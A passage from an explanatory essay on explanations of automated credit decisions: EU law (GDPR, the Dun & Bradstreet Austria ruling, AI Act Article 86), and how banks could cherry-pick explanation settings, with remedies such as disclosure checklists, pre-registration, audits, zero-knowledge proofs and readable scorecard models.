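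Huang and Grote therefore provisionally conclude that using counterfactual explanations to contest decisions is harder and takes more resources than it seems. They would still keep these explanations, but they propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from case workers who know the law, the field and the statistics. Behm could then ask about his personality test instead of hoping that the employer mentioned it.

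This proposal answers one part of Bordt and colleagues' argument, that the bank controls the explanation. The applicant chooses the counterfactual, so the bank cannot pick a convenient one, although it still chooses the model. The main obstacle is setting a limit on questions, because too many could let people reconstruct the model or infer private information about others, while too few might miss the combination of inputs that matters.

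Case workers also cost money, and knowledge of how a model works may mostly help well-off people game it. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is acceptable, and they report no trial of whether people would find more errors.

### What European law requires

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person solely by automated means, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Uber was fined €825 million over automated decisions under Article 22.

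Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's introduction and lacks the binding force of the articles. In 2022, lawyers disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation, and Bordt and colleagues expected that the Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

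The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the explanation of an automated credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain personal data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

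The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a form the person can understand. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

The words "actually applied" support Bordt and colleagues' premise that the law needs true explanations. The case also shows that a person can sometimes challenge an explanation without access to the model. CK had a letter that implied good credit and a refusal that implied the opposite, and the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information was wrong. The Court of Justice added that the agency would have to explain the difference. A more careful provider would have sent an explanation that matched the refusal.

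The ruling leaves the choice among true explanations largely open. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be sufficient to tell people to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result, and its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion. A counterfactual fits that description, but neither document specifies which variations a company must mention. An applicant could argue that "earn €10,000 more" doesn't help them contest the decision, but the Court didn't address whether that argument would succeed.

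An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the rest

The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list as a general requirement. If a company believes that the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. These bodies are closer to the examiner Bordt and colleagues have in mind, and the GDPR allows supervisory authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work. The ruling requires these bodies to balance competing interests but doesn't require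 them to test the model.

People can find errors like Aisha's without an explanation, because a separate part of Article 15, as the Court noted, entitles them to see their data and check that it is correct. For CK, even a ruling in her favour was slow to have any effect. The Court's judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court had found that the agency violated the GDPR, and it sent the case back to Vienna. The law may also change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 includes amendments to the GDPR.

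### The AI Act

The draft of the EU's AI Act that Bordt and colleagues discussed required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but it gave the people affected no right to an explanation. Negotiators later added that right, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

The adopted text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit.

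Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR's rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 is mainly useful for decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. The article doesn't specify an explanation method or any settings, so a bank could have the same choice among true explanations as under the GDPR.

The article also doesn't mention a right to contest the decision. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a reasonable reading of what "meaningful" should require, but the article doesn't state it explicitly.

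The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the default date for provisions without a date of their own in the Act's timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. But the amending law published in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that these sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A rejected applicant may therefore struggle to use Article 86 before then, because the bank can reply that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk.

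Under the amending law, operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect must comply only if they significantly change the design afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this would let a private bank avoid Article 86 indefinitely for a credit model that it starts using before December 2027 and never substantially redesigns. Applicants would still have their GDPR rights if the decision was fully automated.

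## Fixing, reporting and checking the settings

EU law gives some rejected applicants a right to an explanation but doesn't specify which method or settings the bank must use. A regulator could require the bank to report its settings, make it fix them before it sees any explanations, or let an outsider check the results. Each remedy is more effective than the one before it, but also more expensive.

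### Reporting the settings

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attributions. Items R1 to R3 specify the question, R4 to R7 the method, and R8 to R10 the evidence that the explanation is sound. The table shows the completed checklist for the loan applicant who scored 40, whose SHAP scores against all past applicants were −15 for debt, −8 for income and −5 for time in the job.

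| Item | Entry for the loan applicant | Problem the entry would expose |
|---|---|---|
| R1: model and output | Linear score; the bank lends at 60 or above | The attribution explains a different output from the one the reader has in mind |
| R2: features and display | Income, debt and years in the job, one column each, with signs | One fact is split between several columns, or the signs are missing |
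| R3: reference data | All past applicants, averaging €34,000, €5,000 and three years | The comparison group makes an awkward feature score zero |
| R4: missing features | Filled independently of the known ones | A feature the model never uses gets credit, as it can with conditional filling |
| R5: sampling or path | Exact formula, no sampled subsets | The sampling scheme is a poor one |
| R6: mathematical guarantees | Scores add up to 40 − 68 = −28 | The list leaves out a reason |
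| R7: approximation and seeds | Full reference data, no random draws | The scores could change in another run |
| R8: sanity check | Scores change when the weights are randomised | The explanation ignores the model |
| R9: quality and stability | Cutting debt to €5,000 adds 15 points, as predicted; €1,000 more income changes one SHAP score by 2 | The scores predict the output badly or jump between similar applicants |
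| R10: known failure modes | Income and time in the job are correlated, so conditional filling would divide the credit differently | Readers trust the ranking too much |

R1 looks like a formality, but the choice of output can change the main reason. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 50 per cent risk of default, which is a log-odds of 0. Eight of the ten people in the reference data differ from the applicant only in having less debt, and their log-odds are −1 (a 27 per cent risk). The other two differ only in having more savings, and their log-odds are −6 (a 0.2 per cent risk). Each comparison involves a single difference, so that feature gets all the credit:

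| Output explained | Score for debt | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 |
| Probability | 0.8 × 0.231 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.498 = 0.10 |

The main reason is savings on the first scale and debt on the second, although the model, applicant and reference data are the same.

For R8, the analyst either replaces the model's weights with random values or retrains the model on shuffled labels, then checks whether the explanation changes. This would expose a bank that told every applicant that income was the main reason. But the checklist requires only one of these checks, so an analyst could run both and report the one with the better result. R9 also lets the analyst choose from a list of quality scores.

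Sarpong and Commey's example shows that a filled-in checklist can still have gaps. The example uses TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that calculates exact scores for tree models, to explain a model of default risk. The entry for R7 reads "exact computation; no sampling error". But the calculation uses 1,000 reference rows, and if the training data has more rows than that, another 1,000 would give somewhat different scores. The entry for R9 gives an infidelity of 0.012 but no stability score, although the item calls for both. Infidelity is a squared error, so 0.012 means a typical error of about 0.11, or 11 percentage points of default risk. That may be too large for some uses, and the example gives nothing to compare it with.

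Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, "not as a community-ratified standard". They compared their survey with ten earlier surveys of explanation methods, none of which had a checklist, but the comparison doesn't cover checklists published elsewhere.

Formal standards are broader. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025) describes methods for explaining AI systems to different groups of people. *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), from the UK's national standards body, BSI, describes the document as guidance. ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for disclosures about AI systems and doesn't prescribe steps. Both documents can make disclosures easier to compare, but they leave the choice of settings to the bank.

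As a short-term measure, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require providers to disclose their explanation method and settings. They expect this to make it harder for providers to keep changing their settings, but not to prevent all manipulation. An examiner who read under R3 that the bank had compared an applicant only with members of the same group would know why group membership scored zero. Most applicants would probably learn little from ten technical entries. The bank could also have looked at 20 explanations and chosen one before filling in the entries.

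### Fixing the specification in advance

In the earlier example, a bank could omit a certain feature for 88 per cent of applicants if it could look at 20 independent settings, but for only 10 per cent if it had to commit to one of those settings beforehand.

This works only if the specification leaves nothing to decide later. Hinns and colleagues point out that reporting the random seed isn't enough, because the provider may have tried several and reported the most convenient. They suggest that providers declare a set of seeds in advance or combine the results from several seeds.

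The specification also needs a rule for ties. In a loan example from Hinns and colleagues, three of the five counterfactuals change three features each, and the tie is broken by identification number. If the bank assigns the numbers, it can decide which of the three comes first. Ranking tied candidates by a fixed distance measure would give it less control over the order. Hinns and colleagues add that frequent ties suggest the main ranking rule is too coarse.

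A time limit can also affect the result, because a faster computer searches further in the same number of seconds and may find a different counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of model evaluations or search steps. If a time limit is unavoidable, the provider should also report the hardware.

Researchers do something similar when they pre-register a study, publishing their analysis plan before they see the results. Sharma and colleagues think such plans could help prevent X-hacking if they cover all the models and model settings that an automated search might try. If a plan fixed only the SHAP settings, the bank could still look for another model.

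Even with a complete plan, the bank can choose a convenient specification before it commits. It could test 20 specifications on past applicants and pick the one that omits the feature most often, perhaps for 25 per cent of applicants. The bank gains less this way than by choosing separately for each applicant, because it has to use the same specification for everyone.

Some settings, however, hide a feature for every applicant. For example, comparing each applicant only with reference data from their own group hides the influence of group membership. Fixing such a setting in advance would make the omission consistent but would not correct it.

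The bank therefore shouldn't choose the specification alone. Hinns and colleagues want regulators to agree on specifications for each field, covering the types of model, the explanation methods and the rule for ranking candidates. Goethals and colleagues expect different situations to need different methods, and want the people affected to have a say in the choice.

A shared specification also has drawbacks. A poor choice would affect every bank at once, and the specification could prevent a useful comparison, such as comparing a goalkeeper with other goalkeepers. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring several fixed comparisons, for example with all applicants and with approved applicants.

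### Having someone else check the explanation

An auditor who has the code, data and seeds can rerun the stated procedure and check whether it produces the explanation the applicant received. This would catch a bank that made up an explanation or departed from its own rules, but it wouldn't show that the bank chose the explanation fairly.

Suppose the bank runs its program with 20 seeds for one applicant. Eighteen of the explanations mention group membership, but the bank sends one of the other two, along with its seed. An auditor who reruns the program with that seed will get the same explanation. As Hinns and colleagues explain, a successful rerun shows that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation, but not that the explanation is typical of the bank's runs.

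The auditor can learn more by using new seeds. If 90 per cent of seeds give an explanation that mentions the group, the chance that three new runs all omit it is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

A few reruns would therefore show that the explanation was unusual, but not that the bank selected it, because an honest bank that used one random seed would also omit the group for one applicant in ten. Checking many decisions would make the difference clear. Among 100 similar applicants, the honest bank would omit the group for about 10, while a bank that chose from 20 runs each time could omit it for about 88.

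Rerunning the explanation with new seeds can reveal only whether the seed was cherry-picked. If the bank's reference data hides the group, the group will stay hidden in every rerun. To detect this, the auditor has to change the settings within an agreed range and check which claims remain true.

The auditor could also choose the reference data. With independent filling, this need not require running the model again, because each SHAP score is an average of comparisons with single reference people. A bank could calculate and store the scores for every comparison once, and the auditor could then average them over any group of reference people. With 14 features and 10,000 reference people, the bank would store 140,000 numbers per applicant, which is easy. Calculating the scores for all 10,000 people takes much longer than using a sample.

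The auditor's explanation may differ from the bank's for a harmless reason. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output, divide the data into the same features, and use the same reference data and filling. The auditor should then estimate the approximation error of each explanation with a larger run, and conclude that the explanations really disagree only if a difference remains. In the example of log-odds and probabilities, an auditor who didn't check the outputs could wrongly accuse the bank.

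An auditor can also ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues prefer. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) find that a model can pass an audit and still behave differently on later cases. They conclude that an audit needs fresh data, independent of the model and its training data.

Hinns and colleagues give separate advice to each party:

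- Developers of explanation software should let users control every seed and should remove hidden sources of randomness.
- Providers should make their explanations strictly reproducible and disclose the full specification, including how much computation they used.
- Auditors should rerun the stated procedure and vary its seeds and settings, but remember that a match doesn't rule out withheld alternatives.

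The advice to developers addresses a problem that occurred in the SHAP runs by Hwang and colleagues. The seed did not fully control the sampling, so an auditor with the same code and seed might have failed to reproduce an honestly produced explanation.

### Computing time and confidentiality

The computing time needed to audit a sample of applicants can be manageable. The SHAP runs by Hwang and colleagues took about 9.6 seconds per case with 100 reference rows. At that speed, an auditor could explain 36 decisions under 20 settings each in about two hours. With 1,600 reference rows, the same audit would take about 31 hours if the time grows in proportion to the number of rows.

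Getting access to the model is harder, because banks treat their models as trade secrets. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to let an applicant check an explanation without seeing the model's weights:

1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It publishes the LIME settings or commits to them in the same way.
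2. The bank also commits to a random number. When the applicant asks for a decision, the applicant's software sends another. The sum of the two determines LIME's random samples, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a proof that the bank followed the procedure with the committed weights and settings, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.
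4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The bank can no longer use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or try many random seeds and keep the best result. On a server with 64 processors, creating a proof for standard LIME on a small neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. For 10,000 refused applicants, creating the proofs on one such server would take at most about 250 hours, and checking them would take at most 20 minutes.

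Yadav and colleagues tested their system on networks with two layers of 16 units and used only 300 artificial rows per explanation, which makes LIME's sampling error about four times as large as with the default of 5,000. An explanation can therefore be unreliable even when its proof is valid. They acknowledge that their system can't stop a bank from training a model that gives harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. The bank can also commit to a kernel width that suits it.

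A proof of how the bank trained the model would narrow the first gap. With the method in *ZKBoost* (2026), a bank could prove that it trained its private XGBoost model on a particular dataset using the stated procedure. The bank would still choose the dataset and the training settings.

Explanations can also reveal information that helps someone copy a model. According to *Cutpurse* (2026), SHAP scores show how much each feature matters for one input, while LIME also shows the edges of the bin that the input falls into. The proofs in *ExpProof* reveal nothing more about the model, but they don't stop the explanations from revealing this information. Giving every applicant explanations under 20 settings could therefore put the bank's model at greater risk of being copied than giving them to an auditor who is bound to secrecy.

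### Models that people can read directly

The loan applicant's bank doesn't need SHAP, because its model is a short formula that weights income, debt and time in the job. If the bank published the formula and the threshold of 60, the applicant could check the score of 40 and work out every way to gain 20 points, so the bank couldn't disclose only the change that suited it. Nobody would need to choose a kernel width or random seed, or query the model about people who could not exist. Goethals and colleagues argue that the risk of manipulation is a reason to pay more attention to simple models like this one for high-stakes decisions.

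Even with a readable model, whether debt or income was the main reason depends on the comparison group. But an applicant who had the formula and both groups' averages could calculate both answers, so the bank would gain little by reporting only one.

The bank also still chooses which model to use. If it had two records of each applicant's income, it could publish a formula that uses either one. A formula that gives points for the applicant's district wouldn't mention ethnicity, even if district closely predicted it. Readers could see that the district counted and ask why, which is an advantage over a selective letter, but they would need data about the applicants to discover the link to ethnicity.

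There is little direct evidence on how well readable models resist manipulation. In 2023, Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problems with these models but left the question to future research. The main argument for using them is therefore how much choice they remove.

Hinns and colleagues also generalise, in theoretical terms, the case of the two applicants who received opposite advice about an income of €50,000. They show that the simpler the type of model a bank says it uses, the fewer sets of explanations could have come from it, and the easier it is to expose a false account. Retail banks have long used linear scorecards, but they note that this is mostly custom, and that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act limits how complicated a model may be.

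These advantages hold only if the readable model makes the actual decisions. If a bank keeps using a complicated model and publishes a simple imitation of it, the imitation is another post-hoc explanation. Researchers have shown that such imitations can look fairer than the model they describe.

Publishing the formula also gives competitors the whole model and makes it easier for applicants to game. The bank may lose accuracy too. Goethals and colleagues note that organisations use complicated models because they often predict better on complex data. The loss depends on the dataset, and a bank can measure it. A regulator could ask any bank that wants to keep a complicated model to show how many more correct decisions that model makes than a readable one trained on the same data.
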